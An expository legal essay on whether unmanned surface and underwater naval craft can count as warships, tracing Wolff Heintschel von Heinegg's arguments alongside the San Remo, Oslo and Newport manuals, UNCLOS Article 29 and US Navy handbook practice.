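# Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg on the legal status of unmanned maritime systems

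## Why it matters whether a vessel is a warship

An unmanned maritime system (UMS) is a craft with nobody on board that works on the sea (an unmanned surface vehicle, or USV) or under it (an unmanned underwater vehicle, or UUV). An operator on shore or on another ship controls some remotely, while others run autonomously on their own software. Navies use them to hunt mines, watch shipping and attack. But the law of the sea and the law of naval warfare developed around crewed ships, and lawyers disagree about whether a UMS is a warship, some other government vessel, or just a weapon. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German scholar who helped to draft several of the standard manuals on war at sea, argues that a UMS can be a warship.

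Whether a vessel is a warship affects whether it may lawfully stop other ships. On the high seas in peacetime, a foreign navy may stop a merchant ship only in a few situations, such as suspected piracy. In wartime, a State also has the right of visit and search, which lets it stop and inspect a merchant ship to determine whether it may capture the ship. Only certain vessels, including warships, may exercise this right. Suppose a State at war sends an armed USV to stop a neutral-flagged merchant ship that it suspects of carrying cargo to the enemy. If the USV is a warship, the merchant captain has to stop and risks attack by resisting. If it is not, the order may have no legal force, even though a frigate from the same navy could lawfully have given it.

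The case is hypothetical, but the United States has recently both claimed belligerent rights over shipping and used USVs in combat. In April 2026, as Just Security reported, US Central Command asserted a belligerent right to visit and search all Iranian vessels, as well as ships it suspected of carrying contraband, wherever they were. In July the same command hit the naval port at Bandar Abbas with three Corsair USVs, the first American use of sea drones in combat according to Seapower's *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran* (2026), and announced that it would resume blockading Iranian ports two days later. A midsize USV has since sailed with a US carrier strike group, also for the first time, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). No USV stopped a ship in any of these episodes. In the peacetime Caribbean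 operation described in TechRadar's *US Navy's drone boats tracked an $81 million cocaine shipment*, the drone boats followed the smugglers, but warships intercepted them.

### Heintschel von Heinegg's work

Heintschel von Heinegg worked on older areas of naval law before turning to unmanned craft. According to a 2018 CV from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW), he held the chair of public law, in particular international law, at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), and was twice the Stockton Professor of International Law at the US Naval War College, in 2003/04 and 2012/13. Europa-Universität Viadrina's staff page, *Personen*, now lists Markus Beham as holder of the chair and Heintschel von Heinegg as emeritus. He wrote the first chapter, on unmanned systems and artificial intelligence, in MARSEC COE's *The Impact of Technology on Maritime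 Security* (2026), the proceedings of a June 2025 conference.

Heintschel von Heinegg's *Schriftenverzeichnis*, a list of his publications up to 2024, includes much that is relevant to merchant ships and USVs. In 1991 and 1992 he published a two-part article on visit, search, diversion and capture (diversion means ordering a merchant ship onto another course or into a port). Over the next two decades he published articles on mine warfare, naval blockade and submarine operations. He also wrote the entries "Blockade" and "Warships" for the Max Planck encyclopedia of international law. His titles first mention unmanned systems in 2015, and UMS in particular in 2018.

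During the same years he worked on the San Remo Manual, the best-known modern restatement of the law of naval warfare. He edited the proceedings of expert meetings in Bochum, Toulon, Bergen and Ottawa between 1989 and 1992, wrote a 91-page introductory report for the Bergen meeting on visit and search, and sat on the manual's drafting committee. When the manual was published as a book in 1995 with an official Explanation, he wrote the part on measures short of attack, which covers interception, visit, search, diversion and capture. A lawyer advising the merchant ship's captain would probably start with those pages.

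### What an expert manual is, and why it does not bind States

An expert manual records what a group of scholars, government lawyers and naval officers take the law to be. According to the ICRC's page on the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, rapporteurs wrote reports between the meetings, participants commented on them, and the groups then drafted the text, which they adopted in Livorno in June 1994. The rapporteurs also wrote the Explanation. Heintschel von Heinegg co-wrote the Newport Manual, which was published in 2023, with a second edition in 2025. Its experts came from Japan, the United States, Australia, India, Britain and Germany and took part in a personal capacity, as its Japanese co-author, Koki Sato, notes in *海戦法に関するニューポート・マニュアルについて* (佐藤 2025), an article for naval readers. Heintschel von Heinegg also sat on the drafting committee of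 the 2020 Oslo Manual, which covers selected topics of the law of armed conflict.

States do not sign or ratify such a manual. International law comes mainly from treaties and from customary law, meaning the general practice of States that they accept as legally required, and a statement in a manual is good law only to the extent that one of these sources supports it. Courts may use scholars' writings to help determine what the law is, and a manual has about that much formal authority. Its practical influence can be much greater. The American, British, Australian and New Zealand military manuals, for instance, all define auxiliary vessels in terms close to those of the San Remo Manual. These national manuals carry a different weight, because a State that issues one is putting its own view of the law on record.

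Heintschel von Heinegg treats the expert manuals as open to correction, including the one he helped to write. In *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, a 2024 Lieber Institute post comparing the San Remo and Newport manuals, he accepts that lawyers widely regard the San Remo Manual as a statement of customary law, but lists errors in it and rules that may have no State practice behind them. The same test applies to *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which its abstract describes as only a restatement of existing law. That standard is hard to meet for UMS. Only four months before the first edition appeared, Heintschel von Heinegg (2023), in *Year Ahead*, called State practice on their status inconclusive.

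### Article 29, condition by condition

Everyone in this debate uses the definition of a warship in Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS; United Nations, 1982). Article 29 defines a warship only for the purposes of that treaty, which is mostly about peacetime, so using the definition in the law of war requires another legal basis. Heintschel von Heinegg provides one by saying that Article 29 reflects customary law. There is decent evidence for this. Paragraph 13(g) of the San Remo Manual uses almost the same words, and the 1907 Hague Convention VII set very similar conditions for turning merchant ships into warships. Customary status matters in practice because the United States has never ratified UNCLOS, so Article 29 can bind it only as custom.

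The first condition is that the craft is a ship belonging to the armed forces of a State. International law has no single definition of a ship. *From technology to law*, an article that tests military "sea drones" against Article 29, argues that none of the existing treaty definitions depends on having people on board, so an unmanned craft can be a ship. That seems right for a USV the size of a patrol boat, but less obviously so for a small UUV launched from a submarine's torpedo tube, which looks more like equipment. The wording does not limit the armed forces to the navy, though it is unclear whether a State has to own the craft or only control it.

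The next requirement, external marks showing nationality, is easy to meet because a navy can paint a number on a USV and fly an ensign from it.

The ship must also be under the command of an officer whom the government has duly commissioned. Nothing in the ordinary meaning of "command" requires the officer to be aboard, so a commissioned officer in a control room ashore can satisfy this for a remotely controlled craft. According to *From technology to law*, a craft that makes its own decisions with no human oversight does not meet the requirement, because software cannot hold a commission. The second edition of the Newport Manual, however, adds a clarification that a vessel operating independently of human decision-making may still be under an officer's command, as James Kraska, one of its authors, explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025).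 The two texts seem to use "command" differently. A fully autonomous craft has no commander if command means giving the orders, but an officer can command one if it means having authority over the craft and answering for what it does, much as a captain remains in command while asleep.

The fourth condition requires the commanding officer's name, not the ship's, to appear in the service list. This proves that the commander is a naval officer, and a State meets the condition by assigning a listed officer to the craft. The separate practice of listing warships by name goes back to Hague Convention VII, under which a State that converts a merchant ship into a warship must announce the change in its list of warships. Entering a USV in such a list would be useful evidence of how the State regards it, but Article 29 does not require it.

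The remaining requirement is that a warship be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". *From technology to law* treats physical presence on board as essential, which would exclude every fully unmanned craft. Heintschel von Heinegg reads the words in light of the 1856 Paris Declaration, which abolished privateering, and takes their purpose to be discipline. The crew requirement is the only real obstacle for a remotely controlled USV with a naval officer in charge, but a fully autonomous USV must also meet the command requirement.

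### The rule that only warships exercise belligerent rights

Whether a vessel is a warship matters mainly because of the limits on who may exercise belligerent rights, which are the rights of a State at war to attack at sea and to stop, search and capture ships. Heintschel von Heinegg's argument rests on the premise that the exercise of these rights is "strictly limited to warships" as Article 29 defines them. If UMS are not warships, he writes, States might be unable to use them for these purposes in war, unless they are integral components of another surface or underwater platform.

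States take much the same view. According to its summary of changes, the 2017 revision of the U.S. Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* emphasizes that only warships have belligerent rights in international armed conflicts. The historical reason is again the end of privateering. Once States had agreed to stop licensing private ships to attack and capture other vessels, they needed a way to tell which vessels were still entitled to do so.

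His short formula leaves out military aircraft, which also have belligerent rights. Under the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), a military aircraft, like a warship, may intercept merchant ships. The manual's definition of military aircraft, in paragraph 13(j), resembles the one for warships: military marks, a commander from the armed forces and a crew under military discipline. The commander of an aircraft need not be a commissioned officer, but the definition also mentions a crew, so the same argument about unmanned craft arises for aircraft.

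The exception for integral components matters a good deal in the case of the merchant ship. When a frigate searches a ship, its boarding team usually crosses in a small boat that has not itself been commissioned as a warship. According to Kraska's Lieber Institute post, the second edition of the Newport Manual discusses small craft, including some that navies use for visit and search without formally designating them as warships. A USV that a frigate launches and directs from a mile away could plausibly count as part of the frigate in the same way. A USV that has crossed an ocean under the control of an office on land is much harder to fit within the exception, so its own status becomes decisive.

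Some writers reject the premise that only warships may commit belligerent acts. David T. Lee calls the ban on such acts by naval auxiliaries an "oft-repeated axiom". In *With One Hand Tied*, he asks why the type of ship should matter and proposes that auxiliaries be allowed to act as warships do. This is largely an argument about what the law should be, and it contradicts the American handbook and a long line of manuals. If Lee is right, though, a navy could send its USV after the merchant ship without calling the USV a warship, and most of the argument over Article 29 would no longer matter in wartime.

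### Auxiliary vessels

If a UMS belongs to the navy but is not a warship, the obvious alternative is an auxiliary vessel. Paragraph 13(h) of the San Remo Manual defines this as a vessel other than a warship that the armed forces own or exclusively control and are using, for the time being, on non-commercial government service. Tankers and supply ships are typical examples. UNCLOS does not define naval auxiliaries, but the Italian international lawyer Natalino Ronzitti points out that the rules for them resemble those for warships in many respects.

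Like a warship, an auxiliary has sovereign immunity, which protects a State's property from interference by other States. It has this immunity as a government ship on non-commercial service. But Heintschel von Heinegg insists that it does not have a warship's belligerent rights. Paragraph 110 of the San Remo Manual prohibits auxiliary vessels from launching an attack while flying a false flag. In his 2024 Lieber Institute post, he counts this among the manual's errors, because auxiliaries may not attack under any flag and the paragraph implies that they could attack under their own.

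An auxiliary's daily work may be hard to tell apart from a warship's. For a mine-clearing exercise in early 2024, the United States sent two warships, USS *Gladiator* and USS *Sentry*, and Britain sent an auxiliary, RFA *Cardigan Bay*. The legal difference lies in who commands and crews the ship and how the State has designated it. An auxiliary has no right to attack, but it gets little protection in return, since the San Remo Manual makes enemy auxiliaries lawful targets alongside warships.

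The manuals disagree on who may command or crew an auxiliary. The San Remo definition sets no condition about the master or crew. The Newport Manual stated in 2023 that a civilian master, not a commissioned officer, commands an auxiliary; in 2025 it qualified this with "usually". The German military manual requires a civilian crew but accepts ships of any State agency, not only those of the armed forces.

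These differences rarely cause trouble with crewed ships, but they do with the USV in the opening case if a naval officer commands it from shore and it fails the crew condition of Article 29. The USV is then an auxiliary under the San Remo wording, but not on a literal reading of the 2023 Newport wording, because its commander is a commissioned officer. The German definition is hard to apply to a vessel with no civilian crew. The Newport Manual deals with UMS in a separate section, and its sentence about civilian masters may not have been meant to settle this question. Its 2025 wording at least allows the USV to be an auxiliary, which would protect it from interference by neutral States, leave it open to enemy attack, and give it no right to stop the merchant ship.

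## 2012 to 2020: immunity and navigational rights without a settled status

In March 2012 the US Naval War College held a two-day workshop on UMS in Newport, Rhode Island, for 25 engineers and lawyers from the United States, England, Germany and Canada. *Legal Issues Relating to Unmanned Maritime Systems* (Norris 2013), a monograph based on the workshop, lists Heintschel von Heinegg as leader of the discussion on the law of armed conflict. James Kraska and Raul Pedrozo, who later wrote the Newport Manual with him, also took part. Someone else led the separate discussion on the status of UMS, and Norris added material of his own afterwards, so the monograph's conclusions on status are not evidence of what Heintschel von Heinegg thought at the time.

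The organisers asked whether UMS are vessels or mines, and whether the answer depends on how a craft operates, for instance under its own power or on a tether. Norris adds other possibilities. A UMS might be a mere "device", or a component of the ship that launched it, like a craft that a warship sends ahead to check a narrow channel. For a craft that operates independently, he sets out what depends on the answer:

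| | Not a vessel | Government vessel, not a warship | Warship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage through foreign waters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Immunity | Only as State property | Yes, under UNCLOS | Yes, under UNCLOS |
| Seizing pirate ships and hot pursuit in peacetime | No | Yes, if marked and authorised | Yes |
| Belligerent rights | No | No | Yes |

Warship status is the best result for the State that operates the craft. But the United States could hardly claim it for its own UMS and deny it to everyone else's, and Norris warns that the United States would then have to accept unfriendly States' craft in innocent passage through American waters. He also leaves open the options of saying nothing and letting practice develop, or deciding system by system. The workshop was meant more to identify the issues than to resolve them, and Heintschel von Heinegg later described its result as "not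 necessarily conclusive".

### Why "ship" is uncertain

UNCLOS gives ships rights of passage, but it uses "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably and defines neither. Other treaties define them, each for its own purpose. MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, covers vessels of any type operating in the marine environment, including submersibles, because a narrow definition would leave some sources of pollution unregulated. The international collision regulations cover craft that can be used as transport on water. A 1986 convention on ship registration, which never entered into force, covers only self-propelled vessels that carry goods or passengers in international trade.

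A small underwater glider that measures sea temperature is probably a ship under the first definition and certainly not under the third. Norris thinks most UMS would qualify under the collision regulations because they carry sensors or other equipment. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), who thank Heintschel von Heinegg for his help, conclude in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems* that the regulations do not apply to UUVs. Neither view would settle the glider's status under UNCLOS.

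Article 94 is the most awkward provision of UNCLOS for unmanned craft. It requires a State to ensure that each ship flying its flag has a qualified master and officers, and a crew appropriate in qualification and numbers. Schmitt and Goddard take this as a sign that the treaty was written for crewed ships. Norris suggests that zero might be an appropriate number of crew for a craft with good enough sensors, and that the master might be a person at a remote control station. The first suggestion is ingenious but leaves the requirement for a master unmet. The second works for a remotely controlled USV but less well for an autonomous one.

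Another argument is that UNCLOS is meant to be a comprehensive legal order for the sea, so it would be strange to exclude the American *Sea Hunter*, a 40-metre USV with a range of 10,000 nautical miles. Schmitt and Goddard see some sense in this, but point out that States may not want to give such craft a right to enter their waters. In 2017 they thought it was too early for a definite conclusion.

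### His texts of 2015 and 2018

In 2015 Heintschel von Heinegg published an essay on the debate over unmanned systems, and in February of that year he organised a conference in Frankfurt (Oder) called "Dehumanization of Warfare". Singer and Neugebauer (2015) report in *Tagungsbericht über die internationale wissenschaftliche Tagung „Dehumanization of Warfare“* that the accepted label for UMS was "sovereign-immune craft", because there was no agreement on treating them as warships. Their summary of the panel names no speakers, so the remark may not be Heintschel von Heinegg's. The label comes from the US Navy's 2007 handbook, and Norris suspected that the Navy chose the word "craft" to avoid deciding whether UMS were ships.

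In the abstract of *Unmanned Maritime Systems*, one of two chapters he published in 2018, Heintschel von Heinegg calls the legal status of UMS unsettled. He writes that this creates no insurmountable problems in peacetime but could be an obstacle to using UMS to exercise belligerent rights in an international armed conflict. The summary of the other chapter, *Naval Technologies*, lists the status of UMS, their navigational rights in various sea areas, and their use and protection in war as unresolved issues. The peacetime law was therefore also unclear, although a navy can operate a USV for years without knowing whether it is a ship, provided that other States do not interfere with it.

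### Immunity and the drone seizure of 2016

Under the Oslo Manual of 2020, a UMS need not be a ship to have sovereign immunity. It has immunity if a State owns or operates it and uses it only for government non-commercial service. The wording follows Article 96 of UNCLOS, which protects ships in the same kind of service, but the manual's experts applied it to UMS while conceding that many States may not accept them as ships. The experts based immunity on the craft being State property or in exclusive government service. Writing alone in 2023, Heintschel von Heinegg also based immunity on State property.

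The status of the launch platform does not affect a craft's immunity either. A glider that a navy launches from a chartered merchant ship has the same immunity as one launched from a frigate. The manual's commentary makes a reservation for a craft tethered to the platform that controls it, because it is difficult to give such a craft an independent status. A tethered mine-hunting vehicle would presumably share the legal status of the ship that controls it.

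The German navy's 2002 handbook for commanders had taken a different approach, giving UMS immunity to the extent that an immune ship controlled them, according to Schmitt and Goddard. Under that approach, a USV that an operator controls from ashore might have no immunity. The Oslo Manual gives such a USV immunity, and its commentary quotes the American handbook in support. Heintschel v. Heinegg apparently co-wrote the German handbook, since his *List of Publications* includes a German commander's handbook from the same year, written with a naval captain.

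On 15 December 2016, Chinese forces in the South China Sea seized a UUV that a US government ship, USNS *Bowditch*, was operating 50 nautical miles off the Philippine coast. The drone had been collecting data on salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound. The United States called it a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back. According to *New technologies and the law of naval warfare* (2019), China said that a naval lifeboat had found "an unidentified device" and taken it for examination to keep it from endangering passing ships. China returned the drone about five days later.

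If the drone was a ship, as the American word "vessel" implies, it was clearly immune, because UNCLOS gives government ships on non-commercial service complete immunity from the jurisdiction of other States outside the territorial sea. If it was not a ship, the United States could still rely on the immunity of State property. Schmitt and Goddard describe that principle as well established, though poorly understood, and find the American position sound. Norris had been less confident four years earlier, because experts disagreed about whether a general principle of international law protects every object that a State uses for public purposes. The older German approach would probably also have protected the drone if *Bowditch*, itself an immune government ship, was controlling it.

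Under nearly every argument, therefore, China should have left the drone alone. It is less clear how far China agreed. Its explanation concerned what the lifeboat's crew knew, and did not deny that an identified American drone would have been immune. China may have returned the drone quickly because it accepted the American claim, or because it wanted to end the quarrel. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* (2023) adds that the United States has accused Iran of the same violation, and that China apparently did not protest when Indonesia took one of its gliders, although it does react when other countries detain its fishing boats. Perhaps China doubts that gliders are immune, or preferred not to admit that this one was Chinese. According to the article, the immunity of craft that are not ships is not entirely settled.

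### From silence to navigational rights

*Bowditch*'s drone was so far from land that its immunity could be discussed without deciding whether it had a right of passage. That right would have mattered in a coastal State's territorial sea, which is up to 12 nautical miles wide and under that State's sovereignty. Foreign ships may cross the territorial sea only in innocent passage, which means without delay and without harming the State's peace, good order or security. In straits used for international navigation, they have the stronger right of transit passage, which the coastal State cannot suspend and which submarines may exercise submerged. A similar right applies in the sea lanes of archipelagic States such as Indonesia. Ships of all States have freedom of navigation on the high seas and in the exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the belt beyond the territorial sea where the coastal State controls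 resources.

The Oslo Manual gives UMS all these rights in peacetime. According to its commentary, States in general have made no statements to this effect, but their use of UMS for government, scientific and commercial purposes makes it "safe to conclude" that the rights exist.

That inference is weaker for the territorial sea than for the high seas. In customary law, silence can count as acceptance when a State knows what others are doing and has reason to object. The inference is reasonable on the high seas, because everyone can see that States use UMS there and no coastal State has sovereignty over the water. In the territorial sea, many UUVs are hard to detect, and a government's failure to protest against a drone it does not know about is not acceptance. Schmitt and Goddard call a customary right of innocent passage for UMS tenuous, for lack of both State practice and evidence that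 States regard the practice as law.

A second problem is that UNCLOS gives the right of innocent passage to "ships". The Oslo experts left open whether UMS are ships but still concluded that they have this right. Ownership can be a basis for immunity, but not for a right to enter another State's waters, and Norris found no support in treaty or custom for passage by objects that are not ships. He considered whether Article 20 of UNCLOS might imply such a right, since it requires submarines "and other underwater vehicles" to surface and show their flag in the territorial sea, and the treaty arguably would not regulate their passage unless they had a right to it. He thought this argument tenuous because Article 20 governs how to exercise a right that Article 17 gives only to ships.

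In its 2007 handbook, the United States declared that USVs and UUVs "retain independent navigation rights", a phrase that the Oslo commentary nearly repeats. Norris shows that the handbook's wording is ambiguous, because the surrounding sentences concern vessels and may cover only those UMS that are vessels. The handbook is useful evidence of the US view, but does not show what coastal States accept. Writing on his own in 2023, Heintschel von Heinegg was more careful than the Oslo Manual had been, saying that UMS "arguably" have all navigational rights.

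Even if a UMS has the right of innocent passage, it may have trouble exercising it. Passage is not innocent if the vessel collects information to the prejudice of the coastal State's security or does research or survey work, and many military UMS are designed for these tasks. An operator would have to switch the sensors off at the 12-mile line, and the coastal State would have no easy way to check that they were off. When a coastal State doubts that a ship's passage is innocent, it is supposed to give the ship a chance to explain itself or change its conduct. It can radio the bridge of a crewed ship, but Norris could not say who would answer the call for a UMS.

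In practice, the flag State and the coastal State may each apply their own definition of a ship. According to The Strategist, the law is moving towards letting each State decide which of its unmanned craft are ships, since States already decide what to register under their flags. A coastal State that does not accept that a craft is a ship could treat it as an object in its waters and apply its own law to it, subject to any immunity it recognises.

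### Belligerent craft in neutral waters

In wartime, under the Oslo Manual, the rules for crewed warships also apply to a belligerent State's UMS in neutral waters and ports. The craft may not attack from there, lay mines, or use the area as a base or refuge. It may make innocent passage and stay in a neutral port, but normally for no longer than 24 hours. The neutral State can restrict or prohibit passage and port visits if it treats both sides alike. However, the neutral State may not hamper transit passage through straits or passage through archipelagic sea lanes, and the 24-hour limit does not apply to either. In a neutral State's EEZ, a belligerent UMS may operate with due regard for the coastal State's rights, such as those over fisheries and seabed resources.

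The 24-hour limit is harder to apply to a slow UUV than to a frigate. At 4 knots, China's *Haiyan* could travel at most 96 nautical miles in that time, enough to cross a territorial sea but not to follow a long coast. A ship may exceed the limit because of damage or bad weather, but whether a lost control link counts as damage is an open question. A neutral government that finds a silent drone off its coast after 30 hours might not assume that it had a valid reason to stay.

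### Rule 52

The Oslo Manual goes furthest in Rule 52, which allows a State to use UMS to conduct attacks and exercise other belligerent rights, provided that the State's armed forces operate the craft, it bears their military markings, and the people who control or deploy it are under regular armed forces discipline. Control can consist of setting the mission's objectives or limits in advance, so an autonomous craft can qualify. A craft can also qualify if civilians wrote its software.

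Unlike Article 29, the rule does not require the craft to be a ship, to be commanded by a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list, or to have a crew. The discipline requirement remains but applies to the people in control, wherever they are. The commentary acknowledges that it is unsettled whether UMS are warships or "assimilated to" them. It relies instead on State practice, which it says "seems to suggest" that States use, and will use, UMS both to attack and to inspect vessels, though it cites no instance of a UMS inspecting a ship.

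Experts had already taken a similar approach to aircraft in the 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, whose drafting committee also included Heintschel von Heinegg. As Norris recounts, a drone counts as a military aircraft under that manual if the people who control or program it are under military discipline. The drone's belligerent rights follow from that status, whereas Rule 52 gives a UMS the rights without settling its status.

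This is hard to reconcile with the rule that only warships may exercise belligerent rights. Norris noted in 2013 that the rule was not universally accepted and that the American handbook did not address it, but the handbook's 2017 revision did so before the Oslo Manual appeared. Heintschel von Heinegg's own texts of 2018 and 2023 are also stricter than Rule 52, and his seat on the drafting committee does not show that he favoured it.

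One could reconcile the two by treating a UMS that meets the three conditions as equivalent to a warship in wartime, as the manual already does in neutral waters. But crewed auxiliaries are not treated this way, even if they have military markings and a disciplined crew. Under Rule 52, a USV from the same navy could order a merchant ship to stop without a commissioned officer in command.

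## 2021 to 2026: the argument that a warship needs no crew on board

The Oslo experts could leave the status of UMS open because Rule 52 gave the craft belligerent rights anyway. The experts updating the San Remo Manual could not avoid the question so easily, because that manual allows only warships and military aircraft to stop merchant ships. A small group had started the update in 2019. The US Naval War College hosted an early conference on it, where the college's president, Rear Admiral Shoshana Chatfield, cited rapid advances in naval technology as one reason for a close review.

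The group openly disagreed about UMS for the first time at its second session, which was held online and is known as the Canberra meeting. In his 2024 Lieber Institute post, Heintschel von Heinegg reports "considerable opposition" there to counting certain UMS as warships. He does not say which UMS the opponents meant, and he calls it moot to speculate about their reasons, so the arguments against his position have to come from other writers.

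Some members left the San Remo group to write the Newport Manual, whose first edition appeared in May 2023. Heintschel von Heinegg was one of its nine authors, and by the spring of 2024 he no longer belonged to the San Remo group. He says members left because the update was slow and the group had little freedom to change the manual's black-letter rules, the short numbered statements of law that experts adopt and then explain in a commentary. He does not say that anyone left over UMS. Leaving did make it easier to settle whether a warship needs a crew on board, because the Newport Manual has no black-letter rules that need every drafter's consent to amend. But some of its authors had left a larger group that was divided on the question, so the agreement among the nine is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

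### From the Paris Declaration to a crew ashore

Heintschel von Heinegg's 2024 argument starts with privateers. He says that they regularly employed criminals and that the 1856 Paris Declaration was meant to stop States from giving such people belligerent rights. The conditions in Hague Convention VII kept a converted merchant ship from becoming a privateer under another name, and Article 29 of UNCLOS repeats most of them. He concludes that the emphasis in all three texts is "not on manning but on military discipline", and that a ship can therefore be a warship without being manned. He writes that the Newport Manual accordingly recognises every State's right to designate a UMS as a warship.

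Few people would dispute the history. *From technology to law* also traces the crew condition to the ban on privateering, though it concludes that the crew has to be aboard. The purpose Heintschel von Heinegg identifies also fits a remotely controlled USV well. If naval personnel steer the craft and fire its weapons from a base, and answer to a military court for what they do, the State has not handed belligerent rights to a private adventurer.

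The argument's weak point is that it infers what the condition requires from the condition's purpose. A law that requires a signature on paper to prevent fraud still requires paper, even after somebody invents a safer method. Likewise, the purpose of Article 29 could be discipline, and the article could still require a crew on board. Under the usual rules of treaty interpretation, a treaty's purpose helps to settle the meaning of its words but does not replace them, and the words of Article 29 are "manned by a crew".

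A narrower version of the argument, that a warship needs a crew but the crew may be somewhere else, avoids most of this difficulty. Heintschel von Heinegg probably means this version, because he relies on discipline, and a craft without operators has no one to discipline. But he writes that a warship need not be manned at all, which is broader than his argument requires and harder to defend.

States already take the last step, designation, with crewed ships. In March 2020 the US Navy commissioned a floating base as a warship, according to Military Sealift Command's *USS Hershel "Woody" Williams Commissioning* (2020). The ship moved from that command, which runs the Navy's support ships, to the Navy itself, and its prefix changed from USNS (United States Naval Ship) to USS (United States Ship). The same ship thus gained a new status by government decision. But a government can do this only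 with a ship that meets the conditions of Article 29, since those conditions would otherwise be pointless. A government's right to designate warships therefore does not help determine where the crew has to be.

### Existing law or a proposal for new law

In January 2023, Heintschel von Heinegg had sought the same result by a different method. He thought it was time to end the academic discussion because he did not expect it to solve the problem. Instead, he proposed that States enter UMS in their national registers of warships. Each entry would count as State practice, and this practice would "eventually" make UMS warships under customary law.

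The word "eventually" is hard to reconcile with the 2024 post. If UMS will count as warships under customary law only after enough States have registered them, they did not yet count as warships in January 2023. Yet *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, published four months later, is supposed to restate only existing law. The 2024 post also treats the right to designate a UMS as one that States already have, but it names no State that had used that right since January 2023.

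Separating what Article 29 permits from what States have accepted only partly reconciles the two texts. On this view, the definition has always allowed a crew ashore, the opponents in the San Remo group misread it, and registration is a practical way to end the dispute. Treaty law allows for this, since practice showing the parties' agreement on a provision's meaning counts in interpreting it. But in 2023 he was writing about customary law, and in the same post he said that Article 29 already reflects custom. If Article 29 allows a crew ashore, custom should allow it too, and registration would not change the law.

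So the 2023 post is best read as a proposal for making law, and the 2024 post as an interpretation of existing law that many of his colleagues reject. If Article 29 already permits a crew ashore, a navy could lawfully use a properly commanded USV to order the merchant ship in the opening case to stop as soon as it designated the USV a warship. If the law still has to develop, that order would have no legal basis. The merchant ship's flag State could protest, and enough such protests would prevent a new customary rule from forming.

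### Objections and replies

*From technology to law*, published in the Red Cross's law review, contains the fullest objection. It classifies an armed sea drone with no crew aboard as a weapon, even though an officer ashore can command it. Article 29 does not contain the words "on board", so the paper needs a reason for requiring the crew, but not the commander, to be aboard. Ordinary usage may provide one, since an admiral can command a fleet from a distance but sailors normally man a ship by being in it. This argument about the word "manned" is reasonable but hardly conclusive.

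Under the same article's reasoning, a sea drone would count as a warship if the only people aboard were operating its guns. A drone steered from land would therefore be a warship with two gunners aboard, but would become a weapon if they moved ashore and fired the same guns by remote control, under the same discipline. This distinction does not seem to serve any purpose of Article 29.

Its concern about who makes the law is more persuasive. If operational needs can override the conditions in the treaty, States may classify their craft however they like, and the major naval powers will shape the rules for everyone else. The article therefore urges other States to put their legal views on record. The concern also applies to the register proposal, because the States with the most UMS would presumably make most of the entries. A few registers would not amount to general practice, particularly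 if other States objected.

Schmitt and Goddard concluded in 2017 that UMS are unlikely to be warships, even if they are ships, but that this does not necessarily prevent a State from using them lawfully in war. If they are right, warship status matters less for attacks than Heintschel von Heinegg supposes, since a navy can fire a torpedo that has no rights of its own. They wrote before the United States officially accepted remote crews, so some of the practice available to them is now out of date, but the wording of Article 29 has not changed.

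Some supporters of warship status think that unmanned vessels already meet every condition of Article 29 on an ordinary reading. They also dispute that nobody foresaw such vessels when the definition was being developed. If the drafters did foresee them but did not say where the crew must be, the omission would favour Heintschel von Heinegg, though it could equally mean that they thought the word "manned" was clear enough. Submarines sometimes come up as a precedent because navies adopted them in large numbers in the twentieth century without needing a new category of ship, but they had crews aboard, so nobody had to reinterpret the condition now in dispute.

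### Autonomous vessels in the 2025 Newport Manual

A crew ashore is easiest to accept when its members are steering the craft. But according to James Kraska's Lieber Institute post, the second edition of the Newport Manual now states that even a vessel operating independently of human decision-making may be "manned by a crew serving on board another ship or ashore". The manual makes an exception for the explosive, expendable drones that Russia and Ukraine use, which it classes as weapons.

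If software makes all the decisions at sea, the people ashore might plan the mission, watch the craft's reports and repair it between voyages. They could plausibly count as its crew if they can take over at any time. This is much harder to argue once they have lost contact with the craft, although a damaged ship's crew remains its crew when the steering fails. The manual's "may" presumably allows for such differences.

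The passage is not necessarily Heintschel von Heinegg's own view. Four of the nine original authors edited the second edition after about forty people attended a workshop in Newport in May 2024. His 2024 post covers unmanned craft in general and does not explain how the discipline test applies to autonomous craft.

### What a navy could do with unmanned auxiliaries

Even if a warship does need a crew on board, as the objectors argue, a navy does not have to treat every USV as a weapon. *From technology to law* offers only two categories, warship and weapon, but a USV could also be an auxiliary vessel. Under the American handbook of 2022, a USV or UUV that the Navy has flagged as an auxiliary has the same navigational rights as a crewed ship. According to the 2025 Newport Manual, auxiliaries may lawfully supply sensor or weather information in war, for example, as long as this does not involve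 command or control of the associated attack.

An unmanned auxiliary could therefore cross an ocean, carry fuel for the fleet, or follow an enemy frigate and report what its sensors detect. It could not fire a missile at the frigate or order a merchant ship to stop.

That would be enough for surveillance and supply, but not for everything the US Navy has planned. According to Naval Technology (2026), the Navy's new medium USVs will be about 59 metres long and will do jobs ranging from anti-submarine warfare to convoy escort. The Navy is now also considering them for missile strikes. They will sail in formation with crewed command vessels. If the Navy argued that a USV that fires on orders from a destroyer is an extension of the destroyer, the argument would be strained, because the USV is a 500-tonne vessel that left port by itself.

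### What navies have done so far

The clearest official support for Heintschel von Heinegg's reading comes from the United States and predates both of his posts. Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo explain the 2022 revision of the Commander's Handbook in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). Under the new edition, the Navy may designate a USV or UUV as a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means". Neither the officer nor the crew has to be aboard. To take part in hostilities, a craft must either have this designation, which the Chief of Naval Operations gives, or be launched from a warship as an extension of it.

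Pedrozo also co-wrote the Newport Manual, so the handbook and the manual are not fully independent. The handbook is good evidence of the official American view but weaker evidence of practice, because it describes a power to designate but no case in which the Navy used it.
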